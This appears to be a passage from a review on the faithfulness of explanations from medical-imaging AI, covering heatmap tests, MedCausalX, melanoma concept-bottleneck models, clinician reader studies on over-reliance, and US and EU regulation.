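Sadanandan and Behzadan report that two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three checks, which would mean that the problem is in the vision-language models' heatmaps, not the tests. The published figures only partly support this. They include no patch-hiding results for the classifiers, and one classifier placed 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outlines, about the same as the best vision-language model. The negative correlations are stronger evidence because they come from changing the image. But they concern the heatmaps, and a written reason could be faithful even if the heatmap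 beside it is not.

### Training models to reason from the image

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, present MedCausalX, which they trained to locate the anatomy (A), describe the abnormality (P) and then give the diagnosis (Y). They write this order as

P(Y, P, A | I, q) = P(A | I, q) × P(P | A, I, q) × P(Y | A, P, I, q)

where I is the image and q the question. The training data contain flawed chains of reasoning followed by corrected ones, and special markers tell the model when to analyse and when to verify. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, the right format and consistency between steps, which GPT-4o judges.

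The last factor still contains the image, so the diagnosis need not depend on the stated anatomy and abnormality. The consistency reward does not prevent this, because a model can write a consistent argument for an answer it reached another way. The training examples always place a flawed analysis before the correction, so a visible correction may be a learned format rather than a sign that the model detected an error.

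MedCausalX averaged 81.2% on four sets of medical questions, compared with 79.1% for the best competing system. It scored 78.7% for diagnostic consistency, compared with 73.3% for that system, and 36.4% of the things it mentioned were absent from the image and the reference answer, compared with 47.1%. It also located findings more accurately, and experienced radiologists preferred its localisation and descriptions to those of two competitors. These results measure accuracy, consistency and plausibility. Lin and colleagues do not report changing a stated finding to see whether the diagnosis also changes, which they would need to do to support their causal claim.

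Other researchers have trained the answer itself to depend on the image. Zafar and colleagues trained their model, CORAL, with an extra reward for changing its answer when they replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. Its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 56.5% for the model it started from. But when they shuffled the image, CORAL kept the same answer more often than the original model did (69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8%). CORAL gives no reasons for its answers, so its results cannot show whether this training makes reasons more faithful.

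Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with and without erased lesions. In the main test, it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and answered correctly for 84.9% of the original lesion images. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each pair showing the same patient with and without a visible polyp, it did no better than the model it started from. A later version, also trained on unedited images, had a gap of 0.612 on such pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data, larger than the gaps of two of the three leading commercial models used for comparison. Training can therefore make yes/no answers depend more on a visible lesion, but gains on edited images may not carry over to the images doctors see.

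## What lists do to clinicians' decisions in reader studies

A list can change a doctor's decision whether or not it shows what the model used. Researchers measure this with reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images with different kinds of help. Such studies are much rarer than new explanation methods. Allen, Yawson and colleagues found 26 papers on explainable models for skin cancer, only eight of which examined how people interact with the explanations (*Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, 2024).

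### A model built on dermatologists' criteria

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a model that lists reasons for its diagnoses and tested it with 116 clinicians. They first compiled a set of visible criteria, which include thick branched lines, grey patterns, and black dots or globules at the edge of the lesion for melanoma, and a single pattern in a single colour for a naevus.

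Fourteen board-certified dermatologists used this vocabulary to label 3,611 dermoscopic images of 1,981 lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. One labelled every image, and the others each labelled 200 to 300 lesions, so every lesion had at least two annotators. A criterion counted as present if any annotator selected it.

The researchers gave the dermatologists who annotated the images each diagnosis, so that misdiagnoses would not spoil the data, and asked them to select the criteria that explained it. The labels are therefore justifications of a known answer, like the rationales that developers use to train vision-language models. For example, the naevus criterion "melanoma simulator" describes a naevus that looks like a melanoma, so a dermatologist could hardly select it without knowing the diagnosis. One annotator chose it for most of the naevi, and it became the model's most common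 explanation for calling a lesion a naevus. A clinician who reads it learns that the lesion resembles a melanoma, but not which feature rules melanoma out.

The model is a concept bottleneck model with an unusually simple final step. A network decides which criteria are present, and a fixed rule then counts them:

diagnosis = melanoma, if the network detects at least two melanoma criteria; otherwise naevus

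The researchers chose this threshold because it gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. The rule also resembles the seven-point checklist at its usual threshold of 3. It ignores the exact scores, so they can't leak information into the diagnosis, and anyone with the complete list can redo the count. But the annotators knew the diagnosis, so, as with Explicd, training may have rewarded the network for detecting melanoma criteria from anything that indicated melanoma.

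Training also penalised any mismatch between the heatmap for each criterion and the annotators' outlines. The model had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 81% on the test images, compared with 80% for an ordinary network of the same type. Its heatmaps were on average 35.9 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, while the ordinary network's were 4.1 times as strong. Chanda and colleagues take this as evidence that their model learned fewer false associations. However, they had trained the heatmaps to match outlines on the lesion, and Akter and colleagues showed with brain scans that better-placed heatmaps need not be more faithful.

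### Three rounds with the same lesions

The 116 participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse who specialised in skin cancer screening. Each diagnosed 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, and saw one of the images twice. In phase 1 they worked without the model, selected criteria from the same vocabulary to explain their diagnoses, and outlined those criteria on the image. In phase 2 they saw the same lesions with the model's diagnosis. In phase 3 they also saw the model's criteria, labelled as strong or weaker evidence, with outlines of the relevant regions. At least two weeks passed between phases, and the researchers did not tell them that the lesions were the same.

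| Measure | No model | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Accuracy rose by about six percentage points when the clinicians saw the model's diagnosis. Adding the list raised it another 0.9 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.34). With the list, 52 participants did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

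Chanda and colleagues report that the list raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% on average and their trust in the model's by 17.52%. But the paper's averages imply that, on the 1 to 10 scale the participants used, confidence rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each. The larger figures probably average the percentage change for each image. That method gives increases more weight than decreases of the same size, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%.

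The fixed order of the phases makes all these changes harder to interpret. By phase 3 the participants had already diagnosed every lesion twice, so they might have felt more confident even without a list. The study had no control group that saw the diagnosis alone in both later phases, so the researchers couldn't measure this effect. Phase 3 also added the outlines, the strength of the evidence and a video on how to read the explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the text from that of the outlines.

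The list may have helped experienced clinicians more. Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained the most from it. The group that rarely performed dermoscopy had the highest accuracy of any group with the diagnosis alone, and the largest decline when the list was added. But the overall correlation between experience and improvement was only 0.2.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

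A clinician can rely on a model too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting its diagnosis when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its diagnosis when it is right. As rates, they are

over-reliance = (wrong diagnoses accepted) / (all wrong diagnoses by the model)

under-reliance = (correct diagnoses rejected) / (all correct diagnoses by the model)

By this definition, over-reliance in the 2024 study was 63.0% without the list and 67.9% with it. The average increase per participant was 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). This increase is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of almost 11 points, so they don't show that the list was harmless.

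The published figures also allow an estimate of under-reliance. Suppose the model was right about 81 of every 100 images, in line with its accuracy on the test set. Without the list, the clinicians accepted 63% of the 19 wrong diagnoses, or 12.0. They agreed with the model 77.1 times in all, so they accepted 65.1 correct diagnoses and rejected the other 15.9:

under-reliance without the list = 15.9 / 81 = 19.6%

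With the list, they accepted 12.9 wrong diagnoses and 66.6 correct ones, and rejected 14.4 correct ones:

under-reliance with the list = 14.4 / 81 = 17.8%

There were only two possible diagnoses, so a clinician who rejected a wrong one chose the correct one. The estimate therefore implies an accuracy of 72.2% without the list and 72.7% with it, close to the reported 72.3% and 73.2%.

With the list, the clinicians accepted about 1.5 more correct diagnoses per 100 images, but also 0.9 more wrong ones, which cancelled out most of the benefit. This could be because the list made clinicians more willing to agree without helping them tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones, but the differences are too small to establish that.

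These rates also include mistakes that the clinicians would have made anyway. Without the model they were right only about two-thirds of the time, and lesions that the model misdiagnoses may also be hard for dermatologists to diagnose. A stricter measure would count only the lesions that a clinician diagnosed correctly in phase 1 and then got wrong after seeing the model's answer.

### When the list matches the clinician's own reasons

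Chanda and colleagues also measured how closely the model's list matched the criteria that each clinician had selected in phase 1. They used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × (items in both lists) / (items in the clinician's list + items in the model's list)

If a clinician selects two criteria, the model lists three, and they have one in common, the overlap is 2 / 5 = 0.4. Identical lists score 1.

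The average overlap between a clinician's list and the model's was 0.27, and between two clinicians' lists it was 0.28. The researchers call this strong alignment. The model's lists differed from the clinicians' about as much as the clinicians' differed from one another, but two clinicians who looked at the same lesion often had few reasons in common. The overlap with the model was higher when the clinician and the model both diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a naevus (0.23), perhaps because many participants disagreed with the label "melanoma simulator".

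Overlap measures plausibility. It compares the model's list with reasons that people gave, regardless of how the model reached its diagnosis. A multi-task network that diagnosed melanoma from ink could score just as high if its separate outputs for the criteria were equally accurate. In this model, by contrast, the counting rule would connect the list to the diagnosis even if the overlap were zero.

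Trust was weakly correlated with overlap. The correlation was 0.23 in cases where the clinician and the model both diagnosed melanoma, and −0.1 where both diagnosed a naevus. Agreement about the diagnosis seems to have mattered far more, since average trust was 7.55 when the clinician agreed with the model and 4.80 when they disagreed.

These results fit confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. Chanda and colleagues describe how it can affect the way dermatologists read heatmaps. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a lesion and the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume the model used that feature, although the heatmap shows only a location. They argue that an explanation that names the feature solves this problem.

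A named feature removes the guesswork about what the model is supposed to have detected. But the dermatologist can make a similar mistake with a list, because the mole with real streaks and a dot of ink would pass her check. Radiologists may also prefer explanations that give familiar reasons. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of cancer staging, participants most trusted the explanation closest to clinical reasoning.

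### Higher accuracy in the eye-tracking study

A second study by the same group found a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, while a camera tracked their eyes. They first saw the model's diagnosis alone. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain of 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.013). Over 16 images, that gain is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

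The researchers suggest three reasons this study found a significant gain and the earlier one did not. Participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, so they could concentrate on the diagnosis. The model was more accurate, at 86.5% on its main test set. It also showed only the criterion it detected with the most confidence, which was easier to read than a longer list and more likely to be correct. If the last reason is right, a shorter list may help more than a complete one, even though it omits some of what the model detected.

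One study found a gain of 0.9 percentage points and the other found 2.8. Their p-values imply a standard error of roughly one point for each gain, so chance alone could explain the difference.

Order is again a problem because the explanations always came second. Practice or closer attention could improve the second round even if nobody recognised a lesion, so the problem remains despite the radiology research Chanda and colleagues cite, which shows that doctors have a limited memory for images they have seen before. The dermatologists also agreed with the model slightly more often in the second round. Of the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, they agreed with it in 644 without explanations and 658 with them. Following an accurate model more often tends to raise accuracy, even if the explanation doesn't help anyone detect the model's mistakes. The accuracy figures combine cases in which the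 model was right and wrong, so they don't show whether over-reliance changed.

The model also changed between the two studies. In the first, it made its diagnosis by counting the criteria. For the second, the researchers added a separate output for the diagnosis so that they could also train the model on images without criterion labels. This made the model more accurate, but, as in a multi-task model, the diagnosis no longer depended on the list. The significant gain in clinicians' accuracy came from the second study, where the design did not guarantee that the list was faithful. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that faithfulness is unimportant, but the gain is not evidence that the list was faithful.

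In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the model. With explanations, their eyes came to rest on a point 22.7 times on average when they disagreed and 16.7 times when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. Eye tracking can't show why they looked more, and the disagreements may have involved harder lesions. But if agreement does lead doctors to look less closely, they will probably give the least scrutiny to mistakes they share with the model.

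### Good reasons for a wrong diagnosis

A direct test of over-reliance needs many cases that the model gets wrong, so in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) chose 36 lung nodules for which the model was wrong about half the time. They showed these to six radiologists. For 12 nodules the radiologists saw only the predicted malignancy. For another 12 they also saw scores for attributes such as margin and spiculation. For the last 12 they saw the scores and an example image from the model's training data for each attribute.

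When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, they were less accurate with the full explanation than with none, while the scores alone made little difference. They were fairly confident in correct predictions with or without an explanation, but their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise as the explanation grew longer.

Six readers are too few for firm conclusions, and each type of explanation came with different nodules, which may not have been equally difficult. The radiologists also saw only a two-dimensional image of each nodule, without the full scan or the patient's history, so they may have been easier to persuade than usual. Even so, five of the six agreed that the attribute scores had helped them judge malignancy.

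In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) ran a larger and better controlled experiment with chest X-rays. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: the model's diagnosis alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and told participants that each condition used a different model, although the same classifier made all the diagnoses and was right in 70% of cases.

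A text generator used the classifier's diagnosis and the image features to write each post-hoc explanation as a sentence in the style of a radiology report. Three experienced radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Kayser and colleagues point out that factual correctness differs from both plausibility and faithfulness.

Accuracy over all the images was similar in the four conditions. When the model was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. They agreed with the model 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. This tendency to agree helped them when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was poor, and they were then 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps.

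Text explanations were especially misleading when they were comparatively accurate but the diagnosis was wrong. In those cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than if they had seen no explanation. A doctor who confirms that every listed finding is present may therefore become more confident in a wrong diagnosis, even though the findings don't establish the disease.

Poor explanations could be useful when the model's diagnosis was wrong. In one case, errors in the explanation helped participants notice that the model had wrongly diagnosed a partly collapsed lung. Participants did best with text and a heatmap together when good explanations accompanied correct diagnoses and poor ones accompanied wrong diagnoses. In those cases they were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the diagnosis, text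 and a heatmap together tended to make them less accurate than no explanation.

The participants' preferences were a poor guide to these effects. On average, they ranked text first and heatmaps last. They also judged the "model" with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, though the two were equally accurate.

### How typical these results are

Other studies of explanations have also had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

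*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-three of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians. Most of the studies that assessed understanding or trust reported improvements. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the model's mistakes. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect, and one, by Gallée and colleagues, had mixed results.

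The two beneficial designs, both by Cabitza and colleagues, gave doctors something to compare. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other presented similar earlier cases. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such designs work because doctors have to weigh alternatives instead of passively reading support for one answer. An ordinary list of findings contains only reasons in favour, so it does not offer this comparison. Cabitza and colleagues' two studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so the idea needs a larger test.

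More detailed explanations did not reliably help either. According to the same review, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists and found that neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The explanations were handmade, so the experiment tested how doctors respond to a display, not to a real model's reasons. In a breast cancer diagnosis study by Rezaeian and colleagues (2025), 28 clinicians understood explanations less well and became less accurate as the detail increased.

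Explanations from language models can have similar effects. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement, describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues. Radiologists performed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format that doctors know well.

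### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here compared faithful lists with equally plausible unfaithful ones. Chanda and colleagues compared a list with no list, Gallée and colleagues varied how much the model displayed, and Kayser and colleagues varied the format and measured how much of the content was true. Ud Din and colleagues classified their 51 studies by six outcomes, none of which was faithfulness.

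An experiment on insulin doses came closer, though it did not involve images. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), the researchers secretly replaced the model's explanations with shuffled ones in ten cases. But experts checked that the shuffled explanations did not match even a rare clinical situation, so a doctor could reject them for making no medical sense, without knowing anything about how the model worked.

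It is difficult to compare the effects of faithful and unfaithful lists because a clinician sees only the screen. If both lists contain the same words for every patient, they will affect her in the same way, unless someone tells her how each was made or lets her correct the items. An experiment therefore needs cases in which the two lists differ.

Surgical ink could provide such cases. Suppose two models are equally accurate and their lists look equally convincing on ordinary moles. The first diagnoses melanoma only if it detects two melanoma criteria, as in the 2024 study. The second produces its list and its diagnosis as separate outputs. Researchers photograph harmless moles that have one real melanoma criterion, add ink, and select those that both models now call melanoma.

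The first model can diagnose melanoma only if it detects a second criterion that isn't there, so its list must contain a false finding. A dermatologist could notice the error by looking at the skin. The second model can diagnose melanoma because of the ink while listing only the one real finding. Its list is then entirely true, like the explanations that misled Kayser and colleagues' participants most.

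Over-reliance should be lower with the first model if clinicians check the items, and about the same with both models if they mainly respond to the presence of a fluent explanation. The existing studies don't show which is more likely. It is also unknown whether clinicians would get better at spotting false items with practice, because none of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed followed clinicians over time.

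## What a clinician can check, and what regulators ask for

A dermatologist who reads "melanoma: irregular streaks" can look for the streaks herself. She can't tell from the photograph whether the model used them.

### Four cases for one item

Suppose a model outputs "melanoma" and lists irregular streaks as a finding. Here, saying the model "used" the streaks means that its melanoma probability would have been lower if it had not detected them.

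| | The model used the item | The model did not use the item |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks are visible | A real finding contributed to the diagnosis | The finding is real, but the diagnosis came from something else |
| Streaks are not visible | A false finding contributed to the diagnosis | The finding is false and had no effect on the diagnosis |

If the streaks are visible and the model used them, the dermatologist has a sound reason to take the model's diagnosis seriously. But she shouldn't count the streaks and the diagnosis as two independent signs of melanoma, because the diagnosis is partly based on the streaks. Ink or another shortcut may also have contributed to the diagnosis.

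If the streaks are visible but the model didn't use them, they are still evidence about the patient. The clinician should weigh them as she would without a model, and rely on the model's diagnosis only as far as its tested accuracy on similar lesions justifies.

If there are no streaks but the model used that item, part of the case for melanoma is false, so she should give the diagnosis less weight. If the model didn't use the false item, she should still keep it out of the patient's record, but it isn't a reason to reject the diagnosis. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, warn that doctors may reject a correct suggestion only because the explanation method performed badly.

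A clinician who looks at the lesion can therefore rule out two of the four cases but can't tell the other two apart. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, make the same point about explanations in general, that a plausible but unfaithful explanation looks just like a faithful one on inspection.

If the model computes its diagnosis from the list of findings and the software lets a clinician edit that list, she can set "irregular streaks" to absent and see whether the melanoma probability falls. Even then, the model's score for streaks may respond to ink on the skin.

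An accurate list can still draw a clinician's attention to streaks she had overlooked, and a false item can alert her to an error. But she may confirm an item and learn nothing about whether the model used a shortcut. In an invented example, a model calls 100 lesions melanoma and lists streaks for all of them, but it based only 60 of the diagnoses on streaks and the other 40 on ink. If streaks are present in 90% of the lesions in each group, she will confirm the item for 54 lesions in the first group and 36 in the second. Ink was then the basis for 36 of the 90 diagnoses that pass her check, which is 40%, the same share as before the check.

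Her check is more useful if the shortcut also makes the list less accurate, which is the advantage of computing the diagnosis from strict yes-or-no items. If the item were correct for only half of the ink lesions, she would confirm 20 of them, and ink's share would fall to 20 / 74, or 27%.

### Interpretable models, validation or reasons to contest

Researchers disagree about how to protect patients when a doctor can't see what a model used. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models whose reasoning people can follow directly. In her view, a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputes that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She proposes that, for certain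 high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well.

Rudin also holds that each field has to define interpretability for itself, as Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024) note in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In dermatology, the rule for diagnosing melanoma from two or more listed criteria is easy to follow, but it covers only the last step, since the network that detects the criteria is still opaque.

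In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods can't reliably explain a single diagnosis to the doctor who has to act on it. The doctor must decide what the explanation means, and may read into it what she already believes. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it is safe and effective, although scientists only partly understand how it works. Ghassemi and colleagues want medical AI to be validated by similarly thorough testing, and see explanation methods mainly as tools for developers and auditors looking for faults.

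Defenders of expert-style lists say clinicians need reasons they can contest. Aktas and colleagues compare an unexplained prediction to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". They think explanations that use terms such as spiculation are especially suitable for radiologists, who already think in those terms. Jin and colleagues, who based their guidelines partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons, likewise describe explanations as a way to check a model's suggestion and resolve disagreements with it.

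These positions overlap, and much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Rudin and Ghassemi's group both distrust post-hoc explanations of single cases, and Aktas and colleagues see a strong argument for interpretable models when they perform comparably.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. In the studies of bottleneck models, they graded knees about as well as ordinary networks but ranked lung nodules less accurately. Rudin's proposal would favour the bottleneck model for knees, but for nodules someone would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model that doctors can follow.

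The two sides also disagree about whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. Reader studies have had mixed results, and in some of them explanations made wrong diagnoses more persuasive.

Validation has a weakness too, because it can miss a shortcut that is present in the test data. If the test hospital inks suspicious moles as the training hospital did, relying on ink will improve the model's results. The problem may appear only at a clinic that inks every mole. Testing at hospitals with different inking habits or deliberately adding ink could reveal it. Ghassemi's group could accept both as validation, and adding ink would also show whether the list omits something the model uses.

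A dermatologist can use the list of findings to contest the model's reasoning only if the diagnosis depends on the list, so the argument for contestable reasons depends on how the model works.

### What a developer could disclose

A clinician can't run these tests during an appointment, but a developer can run them in advance and publish the results with the list.

| Information | What the developer would report | What the clinician would learn |
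|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether the model computes the diagnosis from the items, and whether other information bypasses them | Whether correcting an item can change the diagnosis |
| Accuracy of each item | How often the model detects the finding when it is present and when it is absent | Which items to believe |
| Interventions | How much the diagnosis changes when each item changes | Which items matter to the diagnosis |
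| Shortcut tests | How the items and the diagnosis respond to ink, rulers or a colour shift | Which influences the list may omit |
| Conflicts | How often the list and the diagnosis disagree, and how accurate the diagnosis is when they do | Whether a conflict is a useful warning |

Overall accuracy is not enough for the second row, because a model can score well while missing most cases of an uncommon finding, as Kawahara's network did with irregular blood vessels. The intervention test for a multi-task model has to change the image or the shared features instead of the item.

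To report conflicts between the diagnosis and the list of findings, the developer first has to define a conflict, for example with a checklist threshold. Suppose the diagnosis is right 90% of the time when it agrees with the list and 60% of the time when it doesn't. A conflict is then a good reason for the doctor to look again. If the diagnosis were right 90% of the time either way, the warning would mostly waste the doctor's time.

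Jin and colleagues ask for some of the same evidence in their guidelines, which set five criteria for a clinical explanation: understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness, informative plausibility and computational efficiency. A list in doctors' own vocabulary should do well on the first two. Truthfulness, their word for faithfulness, has to come before plausibility, because if developers select explanations only for looking reasonable, those explanations may persuade doctors even when the model is wrong.

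To test truthfulness, Jin and colleagues suggest removing features in order of their supposed importance and measuring how the model's performance changes. Another option is to use artificial images in which the researchers control what determines the answer. Informative plausibility means that explanations look reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. To test this for a list of findings, a developer could compare what share of the findings experts confirm in correct and incorrect diagnoses. If they confirm 90% in both, checking the findings won't help a doctor find the model's mistakes.

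Jin and colleagues applied their guidelines to 16 heatmap methods on two medical tasks. The heatmaps were understandable and partly relevant, but they failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. The researchers also caution against treating experts' annotations as the correct explanation, because a truthful explanation may reveal a flaw in the model that no expert would have marked. Still, a list of findings needs accuracy figures for each item because, unlike a heatmap, it makes specific statements about the patient that a doctor may copy into the record.

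Wang and colleagues' framework has five elements: localizability, visual recognizability, physical attribution, model transparency and actionability. Model transparency is the closest of these to disclosing how the list of findings is connected to the diagnosis.

Formal tests of explanations have been rare. Aktas and colleagues cite a review of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021, of which 179 included some form of explanation. Only one used a formal measure of the explanation's quality.

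### Rules in the United States

Neither American nor European rules explicitly require a list of findings to be faithful. In the United States, diagnostic software that analyses medical images is a medical device, whatever explanation it provides. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January.

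The first criterion is that the software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image. One of the guidance's examples of a device is software that builds a structural map of a skin lesion to identify whether the lesion is malignant or benign.

The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring faithfulness. The software must enable a health professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. In one example, software uses a patient's records to suggest what to do after a mammogram. It fails this criterion partly because doctors can't find out which key variables influenced its suggestions.

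However, the fourth criterion only helps decide whether software is exempt. An image classifier fails the first criterion, so even a perfectly faithful list of findings would not exempt it. The guidance also does not describe a test of whether the variables shown to a doctor are the ones that influenced the output.

In another example, a radiologist and software divide the work much as a bottleneck model does. The radiologist describes the findings in an image, and the software uses clinical guidelines to propose a diagnosis from her description. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if it meets the other criteria. If the software also extracts the findings from the image, the agency still oversees it. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an FDA town hall on 11 March 2026, records officials repeating this distinction.

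The agency's binding order *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), published in the Federal Register, covers certain devices that help doctors trained in skin cancer assess suspicious lesions. The order took effect on 24 April 2026 and moved these devices from the strictest regulatory class to one with a lighter review, although most members of an advisory panel had wanted more evidence about their performance in real-world use.

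Under the order, a manufacturer must show that doctors assess lesions more accurately with the device than without it. The device alone must detect at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure clinically. Testing must cover different ages, body sites and skin types. The order also treats over-reliance on the device as misuse and requires evidence that the intended users can use it safely.

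These requirements are close to what Ghassemi's group recommends, and none of them tests an explanation. A device with an unfaithful list could pass, because its diagnoses alone might make doctors more accurate. The labelling rules may offer some protection, because labels must help users interpret all of the device's outputs and identify the risks of misinterpreting them. A list of findings is an output, so a label should arguably warn doctors if the findings may not be the reasons for the diagnosis. The FDA also lists adding an output as an example of a change that would probably need new clearance, so a company would usually have to go back to the agency before adding a list of findings to an approved device.

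In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published a separate set of non-binding transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. As Aktas and colleagues summarise them, developers should communicate a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data, as well as information about the model "where appropriate".

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's performance, limitations and human oversight. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override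 its output.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The duties themselves may also change. The amending regulation allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 where product law already provides equal or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects, so developers of diagnostic software can't yet be sure which transparency and oversight requirements they will face.

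Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 mentions faithfulness or prescribes a type of explanation. A doctor arguably can't interpret a list of findings properly without knowing whether the diagnosis depended on it, but a developer might meet that need by stating in the instructions that the model produces the list separately from the diagnosis. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but Aktas and colleagues note that it does not cover medical devices.

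Hospitals in the EU must already support AI literacy among staff who use these systems. Under the amended Article 4, they must take account of the staff's training and the setting in which they use the system, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A hospital could use AI literacy training to teach doctors that a finding can be present in the image without having influenced the model's diagnosis.
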